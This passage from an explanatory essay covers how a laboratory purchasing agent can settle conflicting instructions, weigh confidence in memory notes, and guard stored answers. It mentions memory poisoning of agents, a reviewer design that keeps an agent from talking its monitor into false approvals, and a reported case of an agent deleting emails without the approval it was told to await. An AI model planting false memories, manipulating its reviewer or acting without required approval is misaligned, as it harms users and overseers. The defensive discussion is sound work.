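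The argument for following the latest answer is that the later person may know something new, such as a fraud warning that arrived overnight. This rule also works well when two deputy managers with the same authority cover different days, and it is usually right when one person has changed her mind. But it favors whoever speaks last, so a researcher who didn't like one deputy's refusal could wait a day and ask the other, who might not know that anyone had refused.

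A new question can show whether the two people actually disagree. The manager may have judged the company's reputation, while the finance officer noticed that its account number was wrong. If the agent shows each of them the other's answer and reason, they may agree immediately. Asking both interrupts two people and delays the order, so it makes most sense when the same conflict is likely to recur and one decision can settle later cases.

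While it waits, the agent needs a temporary rule. In the permission software that Yan built, when several rules cover the same action, the most restrictive one applies. This approach suits the deposit because the laboratory can release a payment it has held but may not recover one it has sent. Using it to settle disagreements permanently would give everyone a veto, and waiting is sometimes unsafe.

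The best choice also depends on what the answers are about. If the manager and the finance officer disagree about whether a company is registered, the agent should check the register instead of choosing between them. If two researchers prefer different antibodies, the agent can store both preferences and apply each to that researcher's orders. If people disagree about whether the agent has permission to do something, it should normally follow the person whose role gives them authority over it. If they disagree about what is acceptable, the agent should ask both of them or someone responsible for both, since being senior or speaking last doesn't make a person's judgement right.

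### Raising and lowering confidence in a note

Later evidence can make a note more or less credible. One way to keep track is a Beta distribution, which represents how likely each possible success rate is. It has two parameters, α and β. Both start at 1, which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In the simplest version, each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. The average estimate is then

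α / (α + β).

A note that has worked once out of once has an average of 2/3, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 99%. A note that has worked 97 times out of 100 has an average of 98/102, or 96%, with a plausible range of about 92% to 99%. Ranking by raw success rate would put the first note higher, at 100%, although one success is very weak evidence.

*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system called BEAM that uses Beta distributions. BEAM estimates α and β with a small trained model that reads the current task and a note together, rather than by counting successes. The same note can therefore have a high estimate for one task and a low one for another. BEAM draws a random value from each note's distribution and combines it with the note's similarity to the task. Notes with little evidence have wide distributions, so they sometimes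 draw high values and get tried.

After each task, BEAM works out which notes helped by rerunning the task, leaving out one note each time. A note gets credit if the agent succeeds with it and fails without it, and counts as harmful if the reverse happens. BEAM uses these results, along with whether the task succeeded, to train the model that makes the estimates.

On five sets of questions in mathematics, science, philosophy, programming and mixed subjects, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 48.2% without memory, 49.5% with the best rival memory system and 53.4% with BEAM. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 48.6%, 52.1% and 54.6%. Performance fell when the researchers removed the estimates and chose notes by similarity alone, so the estimates seem to have contributed to the gain.

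None of this evidence involves human answers. BEAM's notes were lessons the agent drew from its own attempts, and software could check the result of each question. The laboratory can't rerun a payment with a note removed to see whether the outcome changes. If a note's distribution is wide, the purchasing agent should ask the manager about the note instead of trying it out.

A good outcome is also weaker evidence about a person's answer than about a problem-solving method. If a supplier has delivered after each of 97 prepayments, the agent can be more confident that the supplier is reliable, but it has learned little about what the manager prefers and has gained no authority to make the 98th payment. The agent should use outcomes to update its confidence in facts, and the manager's later answers and corrections to update its confidence about her preferences. Permission is either valid or not,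 and the success of earlier payments doesn't affect its validity.

Careless approvals can distort even the estimate of a preference. If the manager clicks "yes" fifty times and the agent counts each click as a success, α rises to 51 and the average to 98%. A crude remedy is to weight each approval by the chance that she would have noticed a mistake. If that chance is 5%, as it was for Anthropic's testers late in a session, fifty approvals would add 2.5 to α and bring the average to 78%.

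### Protecting stored answers

*Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (Sakib and Das, 2026) shows that false entries in an agent's memory can change its later answers even when nothing is wrong with the questions. An entry may be false because a person made a mistake, the agent misread a reply, or someone planted it. Since the agent often can't tell which, the laboratory needs safeguards that work in all three cases.

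The first is to record who wrote each entry and keep the original words. "The supplier says that the manager accepts prepayment" is a claim by the supplier, and the agent must not shorten it to "the manager accepts prepayment." The same applies to the agent's own summaries. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left those out so the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer that, for example, the user had implicitly approved something earlier.

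A person can also approve entries before the agent saves them. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial for developers, builds an agent that can search a collection of documents freely but needs approval to add one. The software records each call the agent makes, and the approval can wait until the person is available. The laboratory probably shouldn't require approval for every note, because a manager who has to approve fifty a week may stop reading them. She could approve notes that affect payments or permissions before they are saved, and review others later, such as one about someone's preferred delivery day.

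Keeping users' entries separate limits how far an error spreads. A researcher's preferences should affect only that researcher's orders, and nothing a researcher writes should change what the manager has permitted. The agent can still share facts once it has checked them. The separation has to apply to retrieval as well as storage, because a search that covers everyone's notes can still bring a private preference or a mistaken claim into another person's task.

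When a bad entry gets through, someone has to be able to remove it. In Cloudflare's example, each save has an undo action that deletes the new document. Deletion isn't enough if the agent merged the new answer into an older note, as Liang and colleagues' system can, so the laboratory should keep the earlier version. It should also record which later notes and payments relied on the entry. Restoring the old note won't recover a deposit, but the finance office can use the record to see which deposits to investigate.

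Agents also need safeguards against losing important limits. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting her messages. This is another reason to have the payment software enforce the rule about first prepayments.

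Finally, the agent can occasionally repeat a question that it considers settled. Suppose that asking costs c, that a note has probability r of becoming wrong in any month, and that a wrong note costs d a month until someone finds it. If the agent asks every T months, the average monthly cost is approximately

c/T + r × d × T/2,

provided r × T is small. The first part is the cost of asking. The second is the cost of errors, since a note that goes wrong between two questions stays wrong for about half the interval on average. The cost is lowest when

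T = √(2c / (r × d)).

If asking the manager costs $15, a note has a 5% chance of becoming wrong each month, and a wrong note costs $24 a month, the agent should ask again roughly every five months. If a wrong note costs four times as much, the agent should ask twice as often. This assumes that nobody would otherwise notice the error and that the manager answers correctly.

How the agent asks affects whether she does. "Do you still allow deposits of up to $500?" is likely to get another automatic yes. Before showing her the stored answer, the agent could instead describe a new case, such as a $450 deposit to a company the laboratory has never used, and ask what she would do. This takes her longer, but if her decision differs from the stored answer, the agent knows it needs to clear up the difference.
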